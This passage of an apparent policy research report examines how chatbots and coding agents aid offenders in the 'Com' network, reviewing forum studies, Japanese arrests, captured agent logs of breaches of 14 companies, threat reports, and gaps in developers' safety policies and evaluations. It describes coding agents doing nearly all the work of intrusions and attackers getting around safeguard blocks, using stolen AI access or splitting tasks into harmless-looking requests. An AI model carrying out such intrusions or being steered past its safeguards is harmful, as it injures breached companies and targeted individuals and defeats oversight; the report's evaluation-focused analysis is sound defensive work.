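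The counter-argument is stronger when it comes to telling an adult, because a child who sent nothing has nothing to confess. Among minors who told nobody about a sexual interaction online, 22% said they felt at least partly to blame, and children should feel much less of that when the image is fabricated. But 45% said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged, which a fabricated image could still cause. Fewer than 100 minors answered this question, and it was not specifically about sextortion.

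Neither Thorn's surveys nor the helpline's counts compare the distress that real and fabricated images cause. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the US who took their own lives after financial sextortion, but it does not say whether any of the images were fabricated. Public awareness that images can be faked probably helps some victims, particularly those with a parent who believes them at once. It helps less against members of the Com, who can also threaten to swat a victim whether or not anyone believes the picture is real.

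## What chatbots and coding agents change

Voice clones and image generators each replace one thing a crime requires. Language models could replace something scarcer, the technical skill needed to break into a company's network, which few members of the Com have. Researchers disagree about how much these models help beginners, partly because some have studied chatbots that give advice and others have studied agents that do the work.

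### From advice to action

Someone who asks a chatbot for a program has to run the code and, if it fails, describe the failure and ask again. A coding agent handles those steps itself. Its developers train the model to write commands in a fixed format, for example to open a file or run a program, and connect it to software that carries out each command and returns the result. The model chooses its next command based on that result, and the process repeats until the task is finished or the user stops it.

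For an expert, this mainly saves time. A beginner may gain more, because beginners often can't tell why something failed or what to ask next. A user in Zhang's tier P1, who knows nothing about breaking into networks, still has to supply some judgement at every step when using a chatbot, but may only have to state a goal when using an agent. A report that a teenager "used AI" in a crime is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of system it was and how much the teenager already knew.

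### What underground forums show

The best evidence against a large uplift comes from criminal forums. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre holds more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched this collection for discussions of AI and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. They used a statistical model to sort the threads by topic. Two researchers then analysed about 3,200 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The study first appeared in March 2026, and a revision extends the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and adds a close reading of 575 threads.

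The study covers the chatbots that forum users discussed, mostly ChatGPT but also Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and various chatbots marketed to criminals. The researchers did not test any models themselves. The first period covers models up to roughly the generation of Claude 4 and GPT-5, and the second includes the updated Claude models that software companies adopted widely from about January 2026. The study does not report results by model, so it can't show whether a particular release made a difference.

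Forum users who could already program said that AI saved them time, mostly on routine code that had little to do with crime. Beginners gained little, because much of the crime discussed on these forums relies on ready-made scripts, which they can buy or get free and which are more reliable than what a chatbot produces. Threads about the chatbots marketed to criminals consisted largely of speculation and requests for free access. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of a beginner succeeding with one, and the apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

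The study also found that learning to hack is a social activity. Newcomers want company and recognition as much as knowledge, and many resented AI-written posts on the forums for that reason. Social motives probably matter even more in the Com, where members compete for status in front of their friends and use private channels that a chatbot can't get anyone into, even though it can explain a technique.

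In the first half of 2026, many forum members started using Claude for coding. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. The revised study concludes that only people who were already skilled were using these tools effectively.

The study's great strength is its breadth, because random samples from a large collection are much less likely to mislead than a few striking cases. But the findings for 2026 are less secure than the earlier ones, because a language model picked 548 of the 575 threads in the later sample. In the first round, the researchers had found that threads picked this way gave a "wholly misleading" picture on their own, because they overrepresented discussions of AI coding.

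A more serious limitation for judging the Com is that the data come from forums that anyone can join, not from the Discord and Telegram groups its members mostly use. The researchers accept that they may be missing such communities but argue that if AI had given anyone a major advantage, guides and tools would have appeared for sale on the forums. That argument is good for techniques that are hard to reproduce but weaker for agents, because anyone can subscribe to one. The researchers found that when users asked for certain kinds of AI-driven bot, others generally told them to use mainstream companies' agents, so no separate market developed.

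### Teenagers arrested in Japan

Japanese police have arrested several teenagers who allegedly used ChatGPT in computer crimes. They are comparable to offenders in the Com, but news reports don't connect any of them to it.

In the earliest of the three cases, three boys admitted using stolen logins and an automated program to sign up for phone lines with Rakuten Mobile, The Japan Times (2025) reported. They had bought more than three billion IDs and passwords from someone they knew through Telegram, according to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025). In the second case, police obtained a warrant in December 2025 against a 17-year-old over an attack on the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés (Jiji Press, *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator*, 2025). In the third, a 15-year-old admitted cancelling other people's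 subscriptions to Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026).

| Case | Ages at arrest | What the suspects contributed | Reported role of ChatGPT | Alleged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten Mobile | 14, 15 and 16 | Bought the logins; the eldest led work on the program | Unclear, but linked to the sign-up program | Resold lines for cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million (about $50,000) |
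| Kaikatsu Club | 17 and 18 | The 17-year-old enjoyed looking for flaws | Helped the 17-year-old create the program | Copied about 7.25 million membership records |
| Bandai Channel | 15 | Found the flaw by studying the service's data traffic | Helped create the program | Cancelled 46,812 accounts |

The Bandai Channel case may not show that AI lets children do what they otherwise couldn't. The boy had been learning to program since about the fourth grade, and police say he found the flaw himself. Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, quotes him as saying that he wrote the original code and asked ChatGPT to help him finish it in another programming language because it ran slowly. If that quotation is accurate, AI sped up an attack that he could already carry out.

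The program's speed may still have mattered, since a slower one might have cancelled far fewer accounts in the same time. Police say the cancellations took place between 5 pm and 8:46 pm on 4 November 2025, an average of more than 200 a minute, and that the boy kept going after the company began blocking him. None of these reports gives the speed of his first version, so we don't know how much AI helped.

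These cases fit the forum study better than they first appear to, because in at least two of them the teenager who worked on the program seems to have already had considerable ability. Evaluators should not treat youth as a sign of low skill. The motives also resemble those seen in the Com. One of the Rakuten suspects wanted attention on social media for a sophisticated scheme, the 17-year-old in the Kaikatsu case told police that finding vulnerabilities was fun, and the Bandai suspect said he had no grudge against the company.

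The Kaikatsu case also shows how other people can use what one person builds with AI. In July 2026, police arrested an 18-year-old over the same attack. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that the program used was the one the Osaka teenager had developed with ChatGPT. The 18-year-old denies parts of the allegations. When a group shares tools, testing what each member could do alone with a chatbot would underestimate what the others gain from the most capable member.

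### An attacker who delegated almost everything

In June 2026, much more direct evidence emerged about an attacker who seemed to have little skill. He had broken into a server and used it to run two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The server's owner copied his files and passed them to security researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 sessions from those files, including the attacker's instructions and the agents' actions.

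The attacker's instructions were often just a few words long. The agent, usually Claude, looked for services exposed to the internet, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had gained access and collected data. It then wrote a report on each break-in, with an estimate of what the stolen data might be worth. The logs record breaches of at least 14 companies. Safeguards blocked Claude nine times and Codex once, but he got around most of these blocks.

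According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the researchers found no confirmation that the attacker made any money. He revealed his identity when he asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name and location, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. Nothing connects him to the Com, so he too is a comparable offender from outside it.

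These logs are better evidence of what an agent can do for an attacker than forum posts are, because they record what happened rather than what someone chose to say. They are weaker evidence of how much the agents added to this attacker's abilities, because nobody knows what he could have done without them. OALABS infers his lack of skill largely from his vague instructions and careless mistakes, but an experienced hacker in a hurry might also write short instructions. He had also obtained several other people's installations of Claude, which suggests he had some ability or help. The published accounts don't include how many companies he tried to attack or how well the 14 were protected.

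The lack of confirmed profit is less reassuring where the Com is concerned. Difficulty cashing out limits ordinary thieves, but a Com member who, like Flowers, mainly wants to show off may be satisfied with proof of access.

The case also suggests that using AI may not be safer for an offender than relying on a human accomplice. An agent can leave a detailed record of every instruction on the computer where it runs, and the service's operator may have records too. A careless user could therefore leave investigators more evidence than someone who phoned a friend for help.

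### What later cases add

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of AI logs that many attackers had left behind. Its main conclusion, close to that of the forum study, was that an attacker's existing skill largely determined the result. Novices produced tools that worked but did little and were hard to improve. In one case, a person with little understanding of programming used a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic. This person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. Objections began to appear in the model's replies as the purpose became clearer, but it had already produced the basic tool.

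Another case involves someone who knew a lot about sending bulk email but had limited programming skill. Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded what he could do. He often specified only the result he wanted, and the agent chose the method and wrote the code. The software was unreliable, and a substantial share of the sessions went to fixing problems that the agent's earlier changes had caused. But he knew enough about email to notice implausible results and demand corrections.

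An experienced phone fraudster in the Com may have good judgement about whom to deceive but little technical skill. Members like this may gain more from agents than either newcomers or the best hackers, so an evaluation that compares only novices with experts could miss the group that benefits most.

A case from October 2026 provides the number of attempts and their cost, which the OALABS logs do not. A researcher at the security company NorForge watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents attack online shops and other company websites. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100, or about one in 12. Successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours. The researcher estimated that running the models cost $5,000 in total, or about $50 per successful intrusion.

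At that price, a teenager could afford a few break-ins, and a failure rate of 11 in 12 would matter mainly to someone who wanted to attack one particular company. Despite the number of victims, the harm is unclear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and one victim said the affected site held only product support information. The hacker may not have been a beginner, since their brief instructions included preferred methods of attack.

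#### Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the cases closest to the Com. It covers accounts that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic suspects that several belonged to affiliates of ShinyHunters, one of the groups behind the Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters alliance. If Anthropic is right, the report documents the use of agents inside or very close to these networks.

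One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Over about 34 hours, the same affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens (digital passes that keep a user signed in) covering over 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another attack, getting from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems took roughly three hours. Anthropic says the operators often may not have understood the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

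Most of these intrusions began with stolen logins, and the operators also used phishing, including by phone. Human deception and AI agents therefore seem to complement each other. A phone call or stolen password gets the attacker in, and the agent then works through an unfamiliar network faster than most people could.

The report gives no ages and calls the people behind this kind of activity "advanced threat actors", so it can't show what a newcomer to the Com could do. Anthropic suspects that they are affiliated with the Com but does not prove it. The company chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical misuse. The report describes uplift in speed, scale and depth, but does not compare the results with what the same people would have achieved without Claude.

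Some affiliates ran their attacks for weeks on AI access stolen from a victim, and the OALABS attacker also used a stolen installation. These attackers don't pay for the model, and their activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. A developer trying to tell who a user is from account details would see the customer instead of the attacker.

### Why the findings disagree

Dates explain only part of the disagreement. The original forum data end two months before the OALABS attacker took over his stolen copy of Claude in February 2026, but the revised study runs until July 2026 and reaches a similar conclusion. Criminals were also using agents before the original data end. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses.

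Findings about one generation of models do not necessarily apply to the next. The OALABS attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least one generation behind the best models when the analysis came out. Newer models are more capable, but some also have stricter safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models in the period its report covers. An old model with weak safeguards may be more useful to an attacker than a new one that refuses to help.

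The difference between chatbots and agents matters more. Most forum discussions before 2026 were about chatbots and coding assistants, whose users still had to test and correct the code. The Japanese reports mention only ChatGPT, not agents. In the OALABS case, the agent tested and corrected the code. Agents also have a greater advantage over ready-made scripts than chatbots do, because an agent can examine an unfamiliar system and adjust, while a script works on the kind of system it was written for.

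The studies also looked at different people. The forums contain many hobbyists and small-time fraudsters, including some who only talk about crime. The logs and company reports mostly concern people who made some progress and then made a mistake or attracted attention. Someone who asked an agent to break into a company, failed and gave up would probably never appear in a threat report, which makes agents look more effective than they are. The forum data may have the opposite bias, since people who find a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret.

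Finally, Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI had changed the criminal economy, while OALABS examined what one attacker had done. A person can break into 14 companies without making money or changing the market for stolen data. In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). Even if he is right, widespread use doesn't show that beginners can now do what they couldn't do before.

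Findings on safeguards conflict. The forum study found that ways around them became harder to find after late 2024 and often stopped working within days, and it concluded that safeguards had made misuse harder for beginners. Talos and OALABS found that safeguards rarely stopped the attackers whose logs they read. This may be partly because many forum users wanted a model that would answer anything, while the attackers in the logs needed help with tasks that are also part of legitimate security work. The logs also come from people who kept using the models, so they may underrepresent people who gave up after a refusal.

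The evidence supports the sceptics about chatbots, at least up to the end of 2025, but it does not justify as much scepticism about agents. The OALABS logs make it likely that someone with modest skill can now break into poorly protected companies, and the October case suggests that doing so is cheap. None of these cases establishes that a beginner used an agent to get deep into a well-defended organisation.

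### Compiling personal details

Doxing a private person often means connecting details scattered across leaked databases and public pages. A coding agent can write software that puts those records into a common format, matches them and makes them searchable.

Anthropic describes one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates doing something close to this. The French-speaking operator ran an online shop that sold stolen payment card records together with the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. The system behind the shop also combined several leaked French databases into a searchable service, and the operator kept developing the shop with stolen AI access. The system was a tool for fraud, but a service that shows where people live could be just as useful for doxing or swatting.

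A clearer case of doxing comes from outside the Com. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude in attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist then built a search engine containing tens of millions of records, some from the break-ins and others from older leaks. Visitors could search by name for people connected to the targeted political movement. The data included national health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. Anthropic stresses that one person built the whole platform and presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious attackers, but it gives little evidence of how skilled the activist was beforehand.

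Fraudsters also use agents to prepare for phone calls. *Crypto Scammer Uses Claude Code to Screen 100,000+ Phone Numbers* (Ticong, 2026) describes an operation that the security company Rapid7 uncovered. The operation's tools checked which phone numbers belonged to customers of cryptocurrency platforms. In one list of 316,002 German numbers, they confirmed 43,066 accounts, and the operator could then add names, email addresses and locations before anyone called. SIM swappers and phone fraudsters in the Com need this kind of research, although nothing links the operation to the Com.

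There is therefore good evidence that other offenders use agents to compile personal information, and some evidence of this close to the Com. How much agents add to what members could already do is less certain. Members could already look people up on sites such as Doxbin, or ask someone in a chat to do it. An agent may save only a little time or money on a single target. It would make a larger difference to volume, since one person could prepare profiles of thousands of people instead of choosing a victim before researching them.

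Automation could also spread mistakes. Two people may share a name, and an old database may list a former address. These mistakes are more dangerous in swatting than in fraud, because a swatter who relies on a false match sends armed police to a stranger's home. An evaluation that counts only correct addresses would miss this harm.

### Sustaining harassment

The evidence that agents sustain harassment is much weaker. Hughes and colleagues found clear signs of automated misogynistic harassment on the forums and consider harassment a more urgent concern than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. But their main example is a service that sold fabricated nude images for about $1 each in 2023. In that case AI supplied material for harassment, which doesn't show that an agent ran a campaign of messages against someone for weeks.

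Organised propaganda provides a closer technical comparison. Anthropic found that a French advertising company had used Claude to produce articles for about 70 fake news sites. The operation promoted them through about 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others that posted comments. Most of the content that Anthropic identified attracted little attention from real people, but a few hundred harassing messages can frighten their target even if nobody else reads them. The operators were a business with staff and money, so the case shows that such a campaign is technically possible but not that a teenager could run one.

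Safeguards may be somewhat stronger when a request clearly targets a person. HEAL Security reports that most refusals in the OALABS logs came when the attacker asked for help making money or targeted individuals and families. But there were only ten recorded policy blocks, too few to establish a pattern. Some requests, such as one to merge two databases, also don't show whom the user intends to harm.

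Some members of the Com may also have little wish to automate harassment, because they enjoy controlling a victim and an agent that sent the messages would do part of that for them. An agent would be more useful to a member who wants to threaten many people at once, such as the executives of a company that is refusing to pay a ransom. There is little public evidence that members use agents for either purpose, so this remains a plausible risk that evaluators should test rather than an established practice.

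## Checking whether existing misuse evaluations cover this actor

Developers test their most capable models for misuse before release, but those tests can miss the Com in two ways. Developers may assume an attacker unlike anyone in these networks, such as a foreign intelligence service, or they may not test at all for a crime these networks commit. They can often fix the first gap by changing the assumed attacker in an existing test. The second needs a new test, unless another team at the company already runs one.

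### Six questions for any evaluation

An evaluator can ask the following questions about any misuse evaluation whose methods the developer has published.

| Question | A usable answer | An answer that leaves out the Com |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the assumed attacker? | Skill, resources, contacts and motive, in enough detail to recruit a matching tester | "Malicious actors", or only states and terrorists |
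| Which harms count? | Named crimes, and the smallest case that counts | Only deaths or losses far beyond those of a typical Com crime |
| What help does the tester have? | The model, its tools and safeguards, and any human helpers | A lone tester with a chatbot |
| How long do they persist? | Hours, attempts and budget | One request, with a refusal ending the test |
| What counts as success? | A completed task or a close substitute, compared with what the tester achieves without the model | An answer that looks correct |
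| Could the victims be children? | Scenarios in which the target is a child and the offender may be a teenager too | Only companies and adults |

Developers have already accepted the principle behind the first question. In its guidance *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks companies to state the main assumptions in their threat models and to include scenarios that specify the attacker. However, it says this work typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world in 2017. A team that begins with such outcomes is unlikely to consider a teenager who blackmails a girl he met in a game.

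The question about help matters because testers can get very different results from the same model. Developers call the effort to bring out a model's full abilities "elicitation". It can include further training, better instructions or several copies of the model working together. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says this effort should reflect the resources of the attackers in its threat models. Zhang points out that outsiders can't check this standard if the developer hasn't described the attacker. To match a member of the Com, the tester may also need a friend helping by phone, since members often have one.

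The number of attempts allowed raises a similar problem. Evaluators often let a model try a task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt works. Zhang asks whether five attempts or 100 better match a given attacker's resources. For a teenager with free evenings and a cheap subscription, 100 may well be realistic.

The definition of success should also fit the attacker's motive, since proof of access may be enough for a member who wants status.

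### Which attackers the policies describe

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' frontier safety policies, as of 21 April 2026. He looked only at cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cyberattack descriptions are the most relevant to the Com.

| Developer | Attacker described for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Amazon | "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with undergraduate-level understanding |
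| G42 | "Even a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | An expert, or a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |
| Meta | No attacker as such, but flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled, low-to-medium-skilled, and "well-resourced and expert" actors |
| OpenAI | "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" |
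| Anthropic, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | None |

Microsoft's "low-skilled actor" is the closest match to a newcomer to the Com, although Microsoft doesn't define the term for cyberattacks.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets a higher baseline of skill. Its threshold is material uplift to someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Flowers would probably have met that description at 17, but an experienced phone fraudster might not, because their skill is in deceiving people. A model could help the fraudster a great deal by explaining things that Amazon's attacker already knows, but a test built around that attacker would record little or no uplift from those explanations.

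OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the phrase "professional hackers", which suggests people who break into computers for a living. Some leading members of the Com do roughly that, but many others are schoolchildren who hack for attention. The phrase "unilateral actors" could include a teenager working alone. Neither phrase specifies a skill level, budget or length of time, so two testers could interpret either one quite differently.

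Five of the twelve policies don't describe who would carry out a cyberattack, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the developers' tests cover the Com. These policies may still discuss cyberattacks, and developers may have more detailed attacker profiles that they don't publish. Microsoft, for example, says that its internal risk models prioritise specific threat actors.

The situation is worse for open-weight models. Zhang found that major developers of these models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about. These developers can't rely on monitoring after release, so they depend more than others on getting their assumptions about attackers right beforehand.

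The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explicitly includes the source of the threat as one of three elements in its analysis, along with where people will use the model and what the model can do. This at least lets an evaluator list a Com member as a threat source.

#### Revisions

Some of the policies have newer versions than those Zhang read. He used Microsoft's February 2025 policy. The February 2026 version adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks Microsoft tracks, but it describes the same cyberattackers.

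Google had also updated its policy four days before Zhang's cut-off. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google later extended, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announce that version 3.1 adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains, meant to identify "less extreme risks" sooner. This change could bring Com crimes within the policy's scope, but the announcement does not name the domains or mention harassment.

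OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework on 28 May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. An evaluator should therefore use Zhang's table as a starting point and check the current version of each policy.

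### RAND's five tiers

Some developers use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, to describe attackers. RAND created it for a report on protecting AI models from theft (RAND, 2024). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses it for the theft of research ideas. Each tier sets a rough upper limit on what an operation can draw on. The placements in the last column are inferred from the cases in earlier sections.

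| Tier | Rough upper limit | Com members who might fit |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise, several days, $1,000 and no existing infrastructure | Newcomers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 and personal equipment | A skilled hacker working alone |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million and major infrastructure, or an insider with fewer resources but valuable access | The strongest hacking groups, such as Scattered Spider |
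| OC4, standard operations by leading state groups | 100 experienced people, a year, $10 million and state support | None known |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 experts, several years and $1 billion | None known |

The Com therefore spans the lowest three tiers. RAND cites Lapsus$'s theft of Microsoft's source code as an example of a severe breach at a company that had invested heavily in security. A developer that considers only state attackers would overlook people who have already broken into some of the world's largest technology companies.

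But a single scale fits the Com poorly. Each tier includes everything the tiers below it can do, and RAND acknowledges that combining skill, money, staff and access this way is a simplification. A phone fraudster might belong in OC1 for technical skill but impersonate an American employee better than many members of a well-funded foreign group could.

The scale is also of little help in assessing the danger from social engineering, the Com's favourite method. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged social engineering feasible even for the least capable attackers, because it succeeds mainly through mistakes by people and organisations. A help desk is therefore exposed to attackers in every tier.

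RAND rated the chance that a single operation succeeds and noted that the overall chance rises when many people try, which matters a great deal for the Com. The hacker in the October 2026 case broke into about one in 12 of the sites the agents tried. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who tried 12 sites would have about a 65% chance of getting into at least one. An evaluation that reported an 8% success rate per attempt could sound reassuring even though an attacker with that rate would probably succeed within a week or two.

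### Why a weapons study excludes people with no skill

Some evaluators leave out the least skilled people on purpose. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes how Amazon tests whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For all but nuclear weapons, testers had to have completed at least one relevant college-level course, or an advanced course at school, but could not have finished a degree in the subject.

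Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for the minimum. Someone without basic scientific knowledge could not act on a model's instructions. Such a person would also struggle at every stage, from understanding chemical names to doing laboratory work, so even a very capable model would add little risk.

Both reasons make sense for these weapons. Each difficult stage in an attack lowers the chance of completing the whole. Someone with an even chance of completing each of five stages would complete all five only about 3% of the time. Excluding people who would almost certainly fail lets the researchers spend their limited time on those whom a model might make dangerous.

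The argument doesn't apply to harassment. Swatting doesn't require a college course, and teenagers with no training already do it. A study without these teenagers would miss some of the people most likely to offend.

An exception in Amazon's own study supports this. The study sets no minimum skill level for nuclear weapons, because the scenario involves smuggling stolen material and no ordinary course teaches that. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat low-skilled and unskilled people as effectively the same group. Their minimum depends on whether a lack of scientific training limits the attacker, and it doesn't limit people who carry out harassment.

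Evaluators can find out how much a model helps newcomers only by including them and measuring the effects. A model may add very little to a single hoax call by a newcomer who can already swat someone without AI, and if that were its only effect, excluding newcomers would lose nothing. But it could also let the newcomer make more calls, hide a childish voice or attempt a crime that would otherwise have seemed too frightening.

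The upper limit on skill doesn't suit the Com either. Gupta and colleagues exclude experts, who could already plan an attack, to avoid confusing existing ability with uplift. But someone in the Com can be an expert in one part of a crime and a beginner in another, so this rule could exclude the experienced phone fraudsters who may gain most from agents.

In other respects, the study shows how fully a developer can answer the audit questions. Each tester received a profile of the imagined attacker, including a life history and motive, and a fixed budget ($7,500 in most scenarios). The first session lasted six hours, and some testers returned for four more. For comparison, other testers had only ordinary web search. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. Across 527 sets of results, the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, and they retested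 the model after adding safeguards. They could not test whether any plan would work in reality, but readers can tell what kind of attacker the results apply to.

Published policies therefore cover this actor only in part. Some include low-skill attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* acknowledges that advanced AI has already enabled some of them. But the published descriptions omit the Com's uneven mix of skills and contacts. Developers could add it without creating a new category of risk.

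### Which harms reach the thresholds

A bigger problem is that existing evaluations leave out much of the harm these networks cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "severe harm", which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The attack on MGM Resorts cost about a tenth of that amount. Neither the harm to Swaddle's 117 child victims nor a long series of swatting calls that each terrified one family would meet either threshold.

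These figures are only examples of severe harm, but OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks have a similar focus. The lowest tier already includes material technical help with active operations that use known methods. OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations, and much of what the Com does to companies would fit this tier. The next tier requires substantial uplift to "small organizations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model that reached this tier could matter greatly to a group like Scattered Spider, so the framework at least partly covers serious corporate break-ins.

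Microsoft's policy is the clearest example of how a policy can cover this actor without covering the harm. It assigns a "medium" risk rating to a model that helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or social engineering by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets, and it allows the release of such a model under Microsoft's ordinary rules. A "high" rating, which requires further review and safeguards, concerns highly disruptive or destructive attacks.

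This leaves a gap between the two levels. The medium level covers help with planning but not execution. A voice agent that conducted an entire help-desk call would go beyond planning, yet the resulting break-in might not be destructive enough for the high level. For example, someone who used the same kind of call to steal one person's cryptocurrency would not cause the serious disruption that TfL's attackers did.

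Harassment and sextortion fit even less well. Several policies now include harmful manipulation, but Microsoft defines it as distorting behaviour or beliefs "at scale", and Flynn and colleagues describe expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI gives election interference and influence operations as examples. An offender who spends months controlling one girl causes terrible harm, but not at that scale.

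OpenAI lists extortion among the crimes under loss of control, a risk category that concerns a model acting by itself. That description does not cover a person who uses a model to extort someone.

The first stage of screening can also miss relevant models. Microsoft decides which models need a deeper assessment by testing general abilities such as scientific reasoning and advanced software engineering. These tests are a reasonable way to find a model that might help with a weapon, but an image editor or voice cloner could score poorly on all of them and still be very useful to a member of the Com.

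### The case for keeping the policies narrow

Developers have a strong reply to this criticism. Frontier safety policies are supposed to be narrow. They cover rare events too large to put right afterwards, and they can require a company to delay or cancel a release. If every crime that AI might assist could trigger the same response, companies would either release almost nothing or stop taking the triggers seriously. Experts on biological weapons are also the wrong people to judge whether a message will frighten a 13-year-old.

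Companies can still address harms that these policies leave out. Usage policies forbid harassment and child exploitation, child-safety teams test models, automated systems monitor accounts, and investigators publish some of their findings in threat reports. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* complements wider practices that address other risks. Microsoft says that it prohibits using its AI services to harm individuals, and that a broader programme handles risks that don't threaten national security or public safety at scale. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of AI products and features in the year to June 2026.

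Monitoring may also suit harassment better than tests before release. A request to find someone's address could come from a stalker or an old friend, and a single message may not show which, but repeated behaviour by one account can reveal much more. OpenAI similarly argues that, for manipulation, measures such as monitoring after release are often better than testing the model beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company had stopped specifically evaluating persuasive ability, even though its recent models had reached "medium" risk.

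This reply convincingly explains why sextortion doesn't belong beside biological weapons, but it is less convincing as evidence that the other measures work. The number of reviews Microsoft's staff carried out doesn't show how many concerned harassment or what they found. A usage policy doesn't show how hard it is to do the things it forbids.

Monitoring has a better record. Anthropic used it to identify the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, and technology companies send NCMEC many reports about people who try to make abuse material. But monitoring works less well when attackers use stolen access, as some of those affiliates did, and it doesn't work at all for downloaded open-weight models.

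The Grok episode also shows why a catastrophic-risk policy cannot replace ordinary safeguards. The xAI policy in Zhang's survey is dated 31 December 2025, when Grok's public account was already editing large numbers of photographs to undress the people in them. The date doesn't prove that xAI neglected the problem, but the policy evidently didn't prevent it.

### What system cards and benchmarks test

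Developers usually describe a model's safety tests in a system card, a document published when they release the model. Some of these tests cover harassment and child safety. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reports how often the model avoided forbidden answers in categories that include threatening harassment and sexual content involving minors. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) describes child-safety tests on subjects that include grooming. Both cards are now several generations old, so an evaluator should ask the six questions again about the card for the model in use.

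Tests like these mainly measure whether a model refuses. That is useful because a model that readily helps with grooming has clearly failed. But a refusal rate doesn't show what an offender could achieve by persisting, splitting the task into harmless-looking requests or using another model. For example, a model that refuses 99% of requests could protect very well against someone who asks once but poorly against someone who asks every evening. The rate also doesn't show whether a forbidden answer would have helped the offender.

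Public benchmarks have similar limits. HarmBench (2024) includes harassment and bullying among its categories and tests whether a model produces forbidden content. AgentHarm (2024) is closer to what a Com member might attempt. Its 110 basic tasks cover 11 types of harm, including harassment, fraud and cybercrime, and test whether an agent will carry out several steps with simulated tools. Both benchmarks measure what the model does by itself, so they cannot measure uplift.

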